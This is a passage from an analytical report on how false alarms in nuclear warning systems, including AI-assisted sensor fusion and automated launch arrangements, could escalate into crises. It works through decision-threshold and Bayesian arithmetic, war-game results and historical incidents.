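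**Seeing the evidence.** The officers at SAC could check NORAD's numbers because they had separate satellite and radar feeds. If an AI program replaced those feeds with one merged picture, an officer would have no means of finding an error, even using all the time available. Calling NORAD might not help either, according to the blog post, if nobody there knew how the program had produced its assessment. The person in the loop needs to see which data the sensors measured, which the software inferred, and which sensors have not yet reported. Shanahan wants explicit disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to an assessment used in planning nuclear options, so that leaders at least know what to question.

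An officer also needs a formal way to report doubts about the equipment. Hart and Goldwater asked whether any checklist could cover every situation. The blog suggests adding an entry for an operator who distrusts the machine but cannot explain its behaviour. The confidence ratings that Blair describes (none, medium and high) concern the threat to North America, and there is no separate rating for a broken instrument. A president would want to know whether "none" meant that working sensors showed no threat or that the crew no longer believed the sensors.

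Doubting a warning does little good if the crew cannot delay the next step. In June 1980, starting engines was easy to reverse, and SAC did so in two minutes. The Pacific Command's aircraft took off because a procedure continued after the reason for it had disappeared. For every automatic action, the reviewer should find out who can cancel it, how long the cancellation takes to arrive, and whether an officer who holds back a warning for one minute would be punished if the warning proved real.

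In *On the Horizon* (Ahmed, Badu and colleagues, 2025), Andrew Fishberg argues that leaders need assurances about how AI in NC3 will perform in the worst case, not just on average. The same standard suits the people who supervise the AI. A crew that catches 99 out of 100 errors in drills may miss the remaining one because it is the most convincing.

### A hypothetical AI-generated warning

This example is hypothetical, and its details are invented unless a source is named. During a crisis, low sunlight on a bank of cloud produces six bright spots near a rival's missile fields. A program that merges satellite and radar data has not processed data from this lighting before. It turns the spots into six missile tracks and gives them a confidence score of 94%. No radar could have detected missiles this early, so the program draws their predicted paths in the radar window, in a slightly paler colour.

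The warning officer sees six missiles in two windows and believes two kinds of sensor agree. On Blair's timetable, she must report her confidence by the fourth minute after launch. The raw radar feed is empty, but it would be this early in a real attack too, so she can't use it to rule one out. The raw infrared image is more useful, because the spots stay fixed to the cloud, while a real plume would move. But she has not had to read one for two years, and she reports medium confidence.

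The officer's rating of the warning leads to a call to the president. If a rule like the one Strategic Air Command (SAC) had in 1980 still applies, the rating also sends bomber crews to their aircraft. If the attack were real, radars should begin to detect missiles between the tenth and fifteenth minutes. They find none, and the officer withdraws the warning. By then the president has heard a briefing on nuclear options, and the bombers' engines have been running for several minutes.

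Suppose her commander responds by telling crews to disregard the program until the radars confirm its warnings. If six real missiles appear a year later, her replacement reports no threat at minute four, and the president gets the call at about minute 12 instead of minute five. Removing the predicted paths from the radar window would have been a better correction, because it would have prevented the officer's mistake without delaying the report of a real attack.

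### A hypothetical quantum navigation fault

In a second hypothetical example, a missile submarine has a cold-atom accelerometer and an older navigation system. After a sharp manoeuvre, the atom sensor's reading is wrong by one full phase cycle. For rubidium atoms and laser pulses ten milliseconds apart, this is a false acceleration of about 0.004 metres per second squared. Navigation computers allow for the changing direction of gravity as a vessel moves around the Earth, which keeps the resulting position error from growing without limit. If nothing else corrects it, the calculated position moves about five kilometres away from the true one and back every 84 minutes.

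The new system's screen shows a position with a stated uncertainty of 30 metres. The older system shows a different position with a larger stated uncertainty, so the navigator follows the ship's rules and trusts the new one. He has hours to find the mistake, and a plot of the difference between the two positions over time would show the regular swing. If he never makes that plot, nobody raises a false alarm, but any missiles the submarine fired might be less accurate.

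A more suspicious navigator asks the captain to raise an antenna for a satellite fix, which makes the submarine easier to detect. The fix agrees with the older system. In peacetime the crew would probably conclude that the new atom sensor was faulty. In a crisis, after briefings on how an enemy might fake satellite signals, they might trust the sensor because nobody can jam it from outside, and tell headquarters that the enemy is interfering with their navigation.

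## Tracing how an error becomes a crisis between states

A false warning can become a crisis between states when a rival sees the response to it without knowing the cause. After a false warning in June 1980, Strategic Air Command's crews first stopped their engines about two minutes after being ordered to start them, and no public record shows that Soviet forces reacted. But a mobile missile launcher that leaves its garage, or a submarine that leaves port ahead of schedule, may be visible to satellites for hours. The reviewer therefore notes how long each action on the list would last and which foreign sensors might detect it.

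Suppose that in the example of the six false missile tracks, commanders also kept bombers in the air for three hours. The rival's analysts would see the bombers but not the sunlit cloud that caused the false tracks. Their government knows it has launched nothing, so it may take the flight as preparation for an attack and move its mobile missiles into the forest. The first state's satellites then photograph the empty garages, and its analysts conclude that the rival had been planning an attack. The empty garages now seem to be independent evidence for the false warning, although the rival moved its missiles only because that warning had sent up the bombers.

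### Reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Schelling (1958) asked whether two states that both want peace could end up at war because each one's fear of attack increases the other's. His example is a householder with a gun who goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he fears that the other is about to.

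For two players who calculate perfectly, the answer in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980) is that fear does not build up gradually. He gave peace a value of 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack *h*, being surprised −*h*, and simultaneous attacks 0. If the rival might attack irrationally with probability *P*, holding back is the better choice as long as

*P* < 1 − *h*.

If *h* = 0.5 and each side has a 20% chance of attacking irrationally, both players stay at peace because each can see that the danger is too small to make the other strike first. If the chance is above 50% on either side, one player attacks in self-defence, the other expects this, and both attack at once.

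Gradual escalation becomes possible once states depend on imperfect warning systems. Short of attacking, a worried government can tell its officers to demand less evidence before they treat a signal as an attack. The officers are then less likely to miss a real attack but more likely to retaliate against a false alarm. Its rival now has more to fear from a mistake, so it relaxes its own standard of evidence too. With a machine-learning classifier, either side could do this by changing one number, the alarm threshold.

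A simplified version shows how the effect multiplies. Suppose some event raises one side's chance of a mistaken attack by *s*, and each side's chance then rises by a fraction *k* of any rise in the other's. The first side's total increase is

*s* + *k*²*s* + *k*⁴*s* + … = *s*/(1 − *k*²).

If *k* is 0.5, the total is a third larger than the original increase. If *k* is 0.9, it is about five times as large, and if *k* is 1 or more, the series keeps growing until someone attacks. Nobody has measured *k* for any pair of states. It could be negative, because a frightened rival may become more alert and harder to surprise. Schelling recognised that this would make striking it less attractive.

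His analysis also implies that a state may gain by paying to improve its enemy's warning system. He compares the two sides to distrustful business partners who each put a padlock on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one. By the same reasoning, an American general has reason to worry about a badly tested classifier in a Russian warning centre.

### The launch threshold

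A leader who must decide whether to fire on warning can make two mistakes, and the balance between their costs determines how certain the leader needs to be. Let *p* be the probability, in the leader's judgement, that the attack is real. If it is real, launching saves *D* compared with waiting, for example by using missiles that the attack would otherwise destroy. If the alarm is false, launching costs *C*, because it starts a nuclear war that nobody intended. Launching looks better when

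*pD* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C*/(*C* + *D*).

With *C* = 100 and *D* = 5, the leader must be more than 95% sure. With *D* = 50, the threshold falls to 67%. Only the ratio of *C* to *D* matters, so the units are arbitrary. Schelling gives an equivalent rule in a footnote.

A government that trusts its submarines to survive and its orders to reach them has a small *D*, since it can retaliate later. If it comes to believe that a rival has found its submarines or can disable its NC3, *D* rises and it needs less certainty to launch, even though the warning is no more convincing. In the example of the six false tracks, the program's confidence score was 94%. A leader who took that score for the probability of an attack would launch if *D* were 50 but not if it were 5.

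The same rule explains why officers take smaller steps on weak evidence. Suppose a needless bomber alert does 1 unit of harm and a timely one prevents 20. An alert then looks worthwhile at any probability above about 5%. But the duty officer probably counts fuel, wear and the risk of an accident, but not the possibility that a rival will respond. If that possibility raises the true harm to 10, the threshold becomes 33%. Many alerts that look prudent from inside one command post would not meet this higher threshold.

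The model offers only a choice between firing now and not firing, but a real leader can also wait for the radars, telephone the rival or send forces to safer places. Waiting is the most important of these options. If *D* is 50 but a five-minute delay would lose only 5 of it, and the radars will confirm or rule out an attack by then, launching immediately beats waiting only when the probability of a real attack is above 100/(100 + 5), or 95%, instead of 67%. A second sensor that reports in time can therefore offset much of the effect of fear.

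*C* and *D* are also judgements about catastrophe that no one can check. A leader who thinks firing back would save no lives may set *D* to zero and never launch on warning. Another may refuse for moral reasons, whatever the numbers. In the model, *p* and *D* are independent, although one fault can raise both. If a faulty switch cuts a headquarters off from its missile fields during a crisis, officers may suspect an attack and also fear that they are losing the means to answer it.

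### Entanglement

Entanglement is the sharing of satellites, radars or networks between nuclear and conventional forces. *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and Control Capabilities* (Acton, 2018) uses the word more broadly, to include nuclear command equipment that has no conventional role but that conventional weapons can damage. The shared equipment includes American early-warning satellites, which watch for nuclear attack and also direct defences against conventional missiles. Russian warning radars also track objects in space, which could help Russia attack American satellites.

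An enemy therefore has ordinary military reasons to attack equipment that a nuclear command depends on. If American defences were stopping Russia's conventional missiles in a European war, Moscow might attack the American warning system to get more missiles through. Washington could wrongly conclude that Russia was preparing a limited nuclear strike, an error Acton calls "misinterpreted warning". Even if Washington did not expect a nuclear strike soon, it might worry about losing the "damage-limitation window", the period in which it could still find and destroy enemy missiles and intercept the rest. American plans to limit the damage of a nuclear war need working sensors, so losing some would create pressure to act while others remained.

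When the United States is the attacker, the main danger is crisis instability. Acton, Li and Zhao (2018), in *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement*, argue that Russia or China might see a conventional American attack on its radars or communications as the start of a campaign against its nuclear forces. Either country could respond by dispersing mobile missiles, and Russia might also put bombers on alert. These steps would protect the weapons, but Washington might read them as preparation for a first strike. Computer intrusions can be misread in the same way, because the victim may be unable to tell spying software from software meant to do damage.

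Acton and colleagues write mainly about deliberate attacks, but a technical fault could have the same effect. In the first minutes, a warning satellite that stops transmitting because of a software error may look the same as one blinded by an enemy. In peacetime, staff would probably look for an error first, but during a conventional war with a power that can attack satellites, they would have good reason to suspect the enemy. A defensive AI program that disconnected part of a shared network could cause the same confusion.

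There are checks before a launch. According to Russia Matters' *Entanglement*, losing its warning satellites might prompt Russia to begin the launch sequence for its land-based missiles, but under standard procedures it would probably not launch them until its land-based radars confirmed an attack or were destroyed. Acton thinks the United States would be more likely to answer an attack on its command system with threats, or with conventional strikes on the weapons responsible, than with nuclear weapons. The Chinese scholars Tong Zhao and Li Bin consider the risk real and growing, but think Chinese policy choices make it somewhat less serious than many foreign experts believe. China has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, and most Chinese analysts trust the pledge more than foreigners do.

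Recent events give the theory a partial test. Ukrainian drones hit a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir in May 2024 and destroyed Russian strategic bombers on their airfields in June 2025. Russia did not use nuclear weapons in response to either attack, which is evidence against any claim that such attacks lead almost automatically to nuclear use. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had little reason to fear that a nuclear strike would follow. An American attack on the same radar would have been a much harder test because it could have raised that fear.

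### Fear without a fault

A government can change its nuclear forces in response to a device that has not failed or does not even exist. A government that believes a rival can track its submarines may keep them in defended waters near home or send more of them to sea. If it believes a rival can read or forge its messages, it may let commanders fire without an order from the capital to depend less on its communications network. The *Introduction* to a 2026 journal roundtable on emerging technologies lists other responses to a feared weakness, including launching on warning and planning to strike the rival's forces first.

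Such a fear is hard to verify. A state that had broken a rival's codes would hide its success to keep reading the messages, and one that had failed might hint that it had succeeded. Submarines are still hard to find in the open ocean with known magnetic sensors, but an admiral cannot rule out an unknown sensor that works better. The rival may also see each precaution. If a state sends extra submarines to sea because of a rumour about a magnetometer, the rival sees more warheads at sea and may never have heard the rumour.

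### War games on cyber weaknesses

The threshold model predicts that a state that doubts its own NC3 will be quicker to use nuclear weapons. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) tested this with 580 players in 115 teams. About 71% were American, and 16% described themselves as nuclear experts. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of "Our State", a nuclear power in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour over a border region.

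The researchers randomly assigned the teams to four groups. Teams in the first group learned that they had a way into the neighbour's NC3, with a high probability of cutting off the neighbour's ability to launch nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Teams in the second learned that the neighbour had the same power over them. The third group was told both, and the fourth neither. Every team then wrote a response to two crises. In the first, the neighbour stirred up an uprising and declared that it ruled the region. In the second, it invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and was considering using them first.

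| What the team was told | Nuclear alert in the first crisis | Nuclear use in the second crisis |
|---|---|---|
| It can attack the neighbour's NC3 | 41% | 21% |
| Each side can attack the other's | 38% | 11% |
| The neighbour can attack its NC3 | 28% | 0% |
| Neither side can attack | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis. In the second, 81% of teams put their forces on alert and 9% used nuclear weapons. Every team that used them had its own cyber weapon. If the groups were about equal in size, 21% is about six teams and 11% about three, so the difference could easily be chance. The contrast between teams with and without the cyber weapon is more convincing.

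Vulnerability alone made many players more cautious. Among players whose teams could not attack the neighbour's system in return, 60% in the first crisis and 48% in the second said that the vulnerability restrained their use of nuclear weapons. Some doubted that the weapons would fire at all. The threshold model misses this effect because it treats a threat to NC3 only as a reason to hurry. A launch order that may not reach the missiles is worth less to the person giving it, so a damaged command system can lower *D* as well as raise it.

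Confidence in the cyber weapon had the opposite effect. In the second crisis, 82% of teams used the weapon when only they had it, and 92% did when both sides had it. Forty-three teams wrote plans to disable the neighbour's nuclear forces. Twenty relied on the cyber weapon alone, 19 combined it with other attacks, and only four did without it. Just over 30% of the teams that had no cyber weapon included one in their plans anyway. Players had received almost identical warnings about the uncertainty of their own weapon and the enemy's, yet they tended to trust their own and play down the enemy's.

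Some vulnerable teams delegated or automated launch authority. One told lower-level commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3. Under those orders, a commander who lost contact because of a failed chip would have to decide alone whether an enemy had caused it. Schneider and colleagues think such choices could lead to accidental nuclear war, even though they remove some of the pressure to fire early.

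The games test the link between what leaders believe about technology and what they do with their forces. They do not test how a rival interprets those actions, because no team faced a live opponent and nobody responded to its moves. No false alarm occurred during play either. The researchers also made the cyber weapon stronger than they thought likely in reality, so that if it had no effect, a weaker one probably would not either. The vulnerable teams' restraint is therefore quite striking, but the other teams may have been bold partly because their weapon was described as so strong.

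The network's structure may also affect the risk of escalation. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that highly centralised processing or command nodes make networks efficient but can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation, while complexity and entanglement make inadvertent escalation more likely. A reviewer who recommends splitting up one vulnerable headquarters should therefore check that the replacement is simple enough for people to tell a fault from an attack.

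### Threats that a computer would carry out

A state might also automate its launch decision to frighten a rival. The Soviet Union built a semi-automatic system, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand, to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. Once switched on, it checked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and for contact with the leadership. If it detected an explosion and found no contact, it passed launch authority to officers in a bunker. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, studied whether a fully automatic version could help an aggressor by letting it claim to have given up the power to back down.

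In one experiment, British participants imagined that Russia invades Estonia in 2030. In the first version, Vladimir Putin only warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft. In the second, he threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon if it does. Some participants were told that the decision to launch would remain with Putin, and others that an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft. They also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the arrangement.

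In a 2023 study of 800 members of the public, respondents' estimates of the chance of Russian nuclear use were about 12 percentage points higher when the threat was automated than when Putin controlled it. About 20% strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 11% for the threat Putin controlled. A second study, of about 1,060 people in 2024, left out a sentence stressing that the computer had the final say. Respondents still found the automated threat more believable, but its extra effect on their willingness to defy Russia was no longer statistically significant.

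The third study involved 117 members of Parliament. On average, they put the chance of nuclear use at 34% after the vague warning, 38.5% after the threat under Putin's control and 39.1% after the automated one. Although the last two figures are practically the same, the MPs were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing Putin's red line when a computer, rather than Putin, would respond. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs felt less certain about the computer, or thought backing down from it would be easier to defend in public. The study cannot show which explanation is right.

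Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) later summarised the experiment in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, writing that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. That summary fits the public's responses better than those of the MPs, who would have more influence in a real crisis. The public also thought an accidental launch more likely under automation, by about 13 points in the first study, whereas the MPs' answers showed no significant difference.

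This experiment tests how people in a threatened country respond to another state's command arrangements. It doesn't test whether they would misread an alert caused by a fault, because the participants knew exactly what Russia had done and why. But it identifies a reason to build a system in which a sensor error could lead to a launch with no officer to question it. Under the rules described to the participants, a missile classifier that mistook a civilian aircraft for a NATO bomber would start a nuclear war.

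### How competition creates new faults

Rivalry between states can cause faults by rushing devices into service, a risk included in the European Leadership Network's framework. A government that hears its rival is adding AI to missile warning might cut the trial of its own program from a year to three months. At the Space Force's volume of 6,500 tracks a month, a year without a false alarm would give an upper bound of about 1 in 26,000 on the error rate, assuming independent tracks. Three months without one would give a bound four times as high, about 1 in 6,500. The program might be no worse, but its users would know less about how often it fails.

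Rapid deployment also leaves operators without experience. The *Introduction* describes a cycle in which users of a new technology swing between irrational scepticism and overconfidence. During a crisis, one crew might dismiss a true warning and another believe a false one, depending on when they received the software and how its first months went. Exaggerated reports about a rival's technology can also drive hasty deployment. The performance of advanced weapons in Ukraine, for example, has differed from what analysts predicted before the war.

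The nearest historical example is VRYAN, a computer program that Soviet officials built to estimate the risk of an American nuclear first strike. They gave it selective data that tended to confirm their existing view of American aggression. Schwartz and Horowitz report that the program's bias contributed to the war scare of November 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of some nuclear forces during a NATO exercise called Able Archer. The program seems to have suffered no technical failure, but its results reinforced the fear that had shaped its data. Historians still disagree about how seriously Soviet leaders took the danger and how much the program influenced them.

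Tight budgets can cause faults, as haste can. A lack of money for separate test equipment contributed to NORAD's false alarm in 1979, but an arms race can increase budgets and so fund better testing. The reviewer should check the actual trial schedule and who could postpone deployment after a bad result.

### Norway in 1995 and Pakistan in 2022

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators saw what looked like a missile fired by an American submarine. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes, Russian officers could see that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

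The radar had correctly detected a large rocket. The failure was administrative, and a perfect missile classifier might have made it worse by confirming that the object was a multistage rocket. Some specialists on Russia's nuclear forces doubt that the country was as close to launching as described in popular accounts.

In the second incident, on 9 March 2022, India fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan by mistake. It flew about 120 kilometres inside the country and crashed near the town of Mian Channu, damaging property but killing nobody. India did not acknowledge the launch until two days later, when it blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. In August it dismissed three air force officers for departing from procedures. Pakistan complained that India had not used the hotline between their militaries. Bloomberg reported that Pakistan had prepared to fire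 a similar missile in return but held back because something seemed wrong.

Good relations may partly explain Russia's restraint in 1995, when it was on better terms with the West than it had been for decades, but they cannot explain Pakistan's. Both incidents, however, involved only one object, with no sign of a wider attack. Russia could watch the rocket's path, and Pakistan could examine the wreckage. Neither had reason to think it would lose its nuclear forces by waiting briefly, so both *p* and *D* in the launch threshold were low.

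Pakistan would have found the same accident much harder to interpret in May 2025, when India was firing armed BrahMos missiles at Pakistani air bases. A Pakistani adviser later said the country had less than a minute to judge whether an incoming missile was nuclear, so an Indian explanation two days later would have come too late to help.

### Does politics outweigh technology?

Sceptics can argue that governments go to war over territory, security and survival, and that a sensor error will not lead a government that wants peace to start a war. Durkalec and colleagues also suspect that politics often matters more, and the war in Ukraine supports this view. Both sides have used cyber weapons, satellites and advanced missiles on a large scale, and the *Introduction* notes that these have not so far led to nuclear escalation.

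Sceptics can also point to rivals who saw a nuclear alert and did not respond in kind. In October 1973, the United States raised its alert level worldwide during the Arab–Israeli war. Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who attended the meetings in Moscow, recalled that the leadership noticed and chose not to answer with its own alert. In February 2022, when Putin announced a "special" regime of duty for Russia's nuclear forces, the United States left its alert level unchanged. These cases are some of the best tests of whether a visible alert leads a rival to respond. However, both alerts were deliberate signals with a fairly obvious purpose, and an unexplained movement of missiles at night might be more alarming.

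No known false alarm has led to nuclear use, even during an acute crisis. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a bear at the perimeter of a base near Duluth, Minnesota, set off a chain of alerts. The wrong alarm sounded at Volk airfield in Wisconsin, signalling that war had begun. The *Introduction*, drawing on Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety*, recounts that an officer recognised the mistake before interceptors with nuclear weapons took off.

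One reply is that the record is short. Nuclear-armed rivals have existed only since 1949, and they have had few crises in which either side seriously expected a nuclear attack. None of the well-documented false alarms involved modern AI. The record also could not include a war that killed the people who would have recorded it, so it may make the safeguards look better than they are.

That reply has limits, because historians would have survived to describe a single nuclear explosion after a false alarm or a small exchange between two regional powers, and neither has happened. Survivors would also know about incidents that nearly led to nuclear war but stopped short. If visible responses to false alarms readily provoked rivals, the archives should contain several cases in which one side moved its forces by mistake, the other side answered, and both later stood down. No such case is publicly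 known. This supports the sceptics, though less than it would if Soviet, Chinese, Indian and Pakistani records were as open as American ones.

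## Estimating how likely the chain is to complete

No case of the whole chain is known, so a reviewer has to estimate how likely each link is and combine the estimates. The inputs in the next two parts are invented, so the results are not forecasts. The examples show how the arithmetic works and which inputs matter most.

### How much one alarm proves

Suppose a warning sensor detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm in one of every 10,000 observation periods. If a period lasts an hour, that is about one false alarm every 14 months. It is tempting to conclude that an alarm is almost certainly real, but the answer also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded. Statisticians call this the prior probability. Writing it as *q*, Bayes' rule gives

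*P*(attack, given an alarm) = 0.99*q* / [0.99*q* + 0.0001(1 − *q*)].

In calm times, *q* might be 1 in a million. Out of 100 million calm hours, 100 would contain an attack, and the sensor would detect 99 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so the chance that any given alarm is real would be only about 1%. If a crisis raises *q* to 1 in 1,000, the same number of hours would contain 99,000 detected attacks and still about 10,000 false alarms, so the chance that an alarm is real would rise to about 91%.

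A leader with a launch threshold of 67% would fire if the probability of an attack were 91%, while one with a threshold of 95% would wait. Both thresholds come from the earlier comparison of the harms of firing and waiting. The 91% depends heavily on the prior, which in practice comes from intelligence officers' judgement, and no sensor could show whether that prior is right. If the officers had put it at 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the probability of an attack after the same alarm would be about 50%.

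A second sensor of the same quality helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. Each independent alarm multiplies the estimated odds that an attack is under way by 0.99/0.0001, or 9,900.

| Evidence | Calm (prior 1 in a million) | Crisis (prior 1 in 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 1% | 91% |
| Two alarms, independent sensors | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| Two alarms, but one false alarm in ten fools both sensors | 9% | 99% |
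| Two alarms, both from the same fault | 1% | 91% |
| One alarm, and the other sensor sees nothing | 0.01% | 9% |

The calm column shows why common-cause failure is dangerous. If the second alarm comes from the same fault as the first, it adds no evidence, and the true chance of an attack is still 1%. Officers who believe the sensors are independent would calculate 99%, which is above both launch thresholds. Even if only one false alarm in a hundred appears on both sensors, the chance of an attack after two alarms in calm times is only about 50%.

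The last row shows the effect of a sensor finding nothing. In the crisis example, this lowers the probability from 91% to 9%, but only if the sensor has had time to detect an attack.

*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) raises the possibility that AI will reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. Suppose a better classifier cuts false alarms to one in 100,000 periods and misses no more attacks than before. A single alarm in a crisis would then mean a 99% chance of attack instead of 91%. For the leader with the 67% threshold, the risk of firing on a single false alarm falls tenfold. The leader with the 95% threshold, who would have waited after one alarm before, would now fire, which creates a small risk of firing on a single false alarm where there was none. Fewer false alarms therefore do not guarantee fewer mistaken launches, though the classifier is still an improvement because it also makes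 true warnings easier to believe.

The same rule explains what was wrong with the 94% confidence score in the example of the six false missile tracks. If engineers calibrated the program on test data in which half the tracks were missiles, a score of 94% multiplies the odds that a track is a missile by about 16. With a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, the score raises the probability to only about 1.5%.

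### Multiplying along the chain

The second calculation covers the steps from a false alarm to a rival's response. In it, "the second channel" means any separate feed or team that could expose the error.

| Link | Calm | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms a year | 2 | 2 |
| Second channel misses the error | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Operators accept the alarm | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Leaders order a visible alert | 0.3 | 0.8 |
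| Rival answers in kind | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| **Product: reciprocal alerts a year** | **0.00006** | **0.004** |

In calm times, this is about one reciprocal alert every 17,000 years. The crisis figure is a rate per year of continuous crisis, though nobody expects a crisis to last that long. A 30-day crisis would carry a risk of about 0.0003, more than five times the risk over a full calm year.

The chain ends in a reciprocal alert, well short of nuclear war. American and Soviet forces were both on alert for about a month in 1962, and neither side fired a nuclear weapon. Estimating the probability of war requires adding further links, for which there is even less evidence.

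Each probability in the table is conditional, which means that it applies only if all the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying average values from separate studies can therefore give a badly wrong answer. Suppose that one fault in ten fools both channels and that the second channel catches 99% of the rest. Its overall miss rate is then

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109.

The estimate for calm periods rises about elevenfold, to 0.00065 a year, even though the second channel catches independent errors as well as before. If a program merged the feeds and operators could not see the originals, every fault would corrupt both channels and the estimate would be 0.006 a year, a hundred times the first one.

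One in ten is plausible. Safety engineers call this share the beta factor, and when they lack better data they commonly use values between 1% and 10% for duplicate sensors. Nuclear forces have also had large simultaneous failures. In October 2010, 50 American land-based missiles lost contact with their controllers for 45 minutes, which would have been practically impossible if the links had failed independently.

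Halving one input at a time shows where effort would pay. The figures below are reciprocal alerts per 100,000 calm years.

| Input halved | Independent channels | One fault in ten fools both |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 65 |
| False alarms a year | 3 | 33 |
| Second channel's independent misses | 3 | 63 |
| Share of faults that fool both | n/a | 36 |
| Acceptance, visible alert or rival's response | 3 | 33 |

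Halving any input halves the result if the channels are independent. If they share faults, most of the errors that get through come from those faults, so making the second channel twice as good at catching independent errors barely changes the result, and separating the channels helps far more.

Shared faults can also affect the operators. An officer who sees missiles on both screens has good reason to believe the warning, as did the officer in the hypothetical example, who saw six tracks in two windows. The chance that an officer accepts the warning might therefore be 0.8 instead of 0.1, which raises the estimate for calm periods to about 0.005 a year, some 80 times the first estimate.

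An AI program that reduces false alarms could still raise the overall risk if too many of those that remain fool both channels. Suppose a program cuts false alarms from two a year to 0.4, but one in ten of the remaining alarms comes from a fault that fools both channels. The estimated risk is then 0.00013 a year, about twice the original. The program would reduce the risk only if that share were below about 4%. A contractor's figures for average accuracy do not include this share.

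The total is very uncertain. If each of the five inputs might be three times too high or too low, and the errors are unrelated, the total could easily be off by a factor of 12. If all five are off by that much in the same direction, the factor is 243. History narrows this range very little. With no known case in 77 years of nuclear rivalry, the 3/*n* rule used earlier for testing classifiers gives a ceiling of about 4% a year. Both 0.00006 and 0.004 are well below that ceiling, so the record rules out neither.

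### A fault tree for inadvertent war

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) contains a much more detailed calculation. The paper estimates the yearly probability that the United States or Russia would launch nuclear missiles because it wrongly believed it was under attack. It uses a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the unwanted event and works back to the failures that could cause it. The analyst multiplies probabilities where several conditions must all hold, and adds rates where any one of several events is enough.

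In calm times, their path to war starts with a false alarm serious enough for a threat assessment conference. Staff must then escalate it to a missile attack conference, and the leader must decide to fire. During a crisis there is a shorter path, in which a routine missile display conference can have the same effect if officers fail to explain the signal before the decision time runs out. A nuclear explosion set off by terrorists could also look like an attack by the other country, but they estimate that this adds very little to the risk.

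The crisis path reflects how NORAD worked. Barrett and colleagues quote Blair, who wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and that any two were enough for high confidence. High tension plus one false alarm could therefore have persuaded NORAD that an attack was under way. Bayes' rule supports giving some weight to tension, but in the invented example the crisis multiplies the odds of attack by 1,000 and a sensor alarm multiplies them by 9,900, so treating the two equally would give tension too much weight.

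Blair also reported that in a nuclear crisis officers would have treated an unexplained sensor outage as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it. Under such a rule, a single broken radar could both remove the check on a false satellite alarm and be taken as confirming it.

The false-alarm rates come from American records for 1977 to 1983, when NORAD held between 43 and 255 display conferences a year for possible threats. It held two threat assessment conferences a year in three of those seven years and none in the others. Barrett and colleagues assumed that Russia's rates were similar and that neither country's had changed much by 2013. They put the yearly chance of a US–Russian crisis between zero and 6%, with 2% most likely because they counted one such crisis in 50 years, the Cuban missile crisis. They then drew 10,000 random sets of inputs from their ranges and calculated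 the result for each.

| When leaders might launch | Median per year | Mean per year | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| In calm times or a crisis | 0.009 | 0.02 | 0.0002–0.07 |
| Only in a crisis | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.00001–0.05 |

The top of the first range is 350 times the bottom, and the top of the second is 5,000 times the bottom. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to particular values. They think their figures for crises and terrorism are probably too high, but they also think the tree leaves out many ways the system can fail.

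The weakest input is probably the leader's decision, because no leader has ever launched in response to a false warning. In the *Appendix and Supplement* to the article, Barrett and colleagues first treated every launch probability from zero to one as equally likely, then adjusted for the single case they thought relevant, Yeltsin's restraint in 1995. This made the average launch probability one in three in calm times. They had no case for a crisis, so that average stayed at one in two. These values follow from a statistical convention for handling ignorance and don't measure how presidents behave. If the true calm-time probability were 1 in 100, the calm-time part of the risk would be about thirty times smaller.

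The crisis figures look high. The average chance of a crisis in the inputs is about 2.7% a year, so a yearly war risk of about 1% from crises alone implies that each crisis has very roughly a one-in-three chance of ending in inadvertent war. The superpowers' survival of the Cuban missile crisis is consistent with this, but few historians would put the risk from false alarms alone so high.

Barrett and colleagues checked their estimate in two ways, neither of them demanding. First, 37 years had passed by 2013 without such a war under roughly the same procedures, which counts against any yearly probability above 8%. Second, their median roughly matches an earlier estimate by Martin Hellman, an engineer who put the failure rate of US–Russian deterrence from all causes at around 1% a year. However, they took their crisis probability from Hellman, so the two estimates are not fully independent.

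### Asking the forecasters

Instead of building a model, researchers can ask people for estimates. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of nuclear specialists. The survey covered 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record of predicting world events. The median respondent spent nine hours on the two questionnaires.

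| Event | Experts: median (middle half) | Superforecasters: median (middle half) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million people by 2045 | 5% (1–18.5%) | 1% (0.15–2.3%) |
| Inadvertent nuclear detonation by 2030 | 1.3% (0.1–10%) | 0.1% (0.01–0.5%) |

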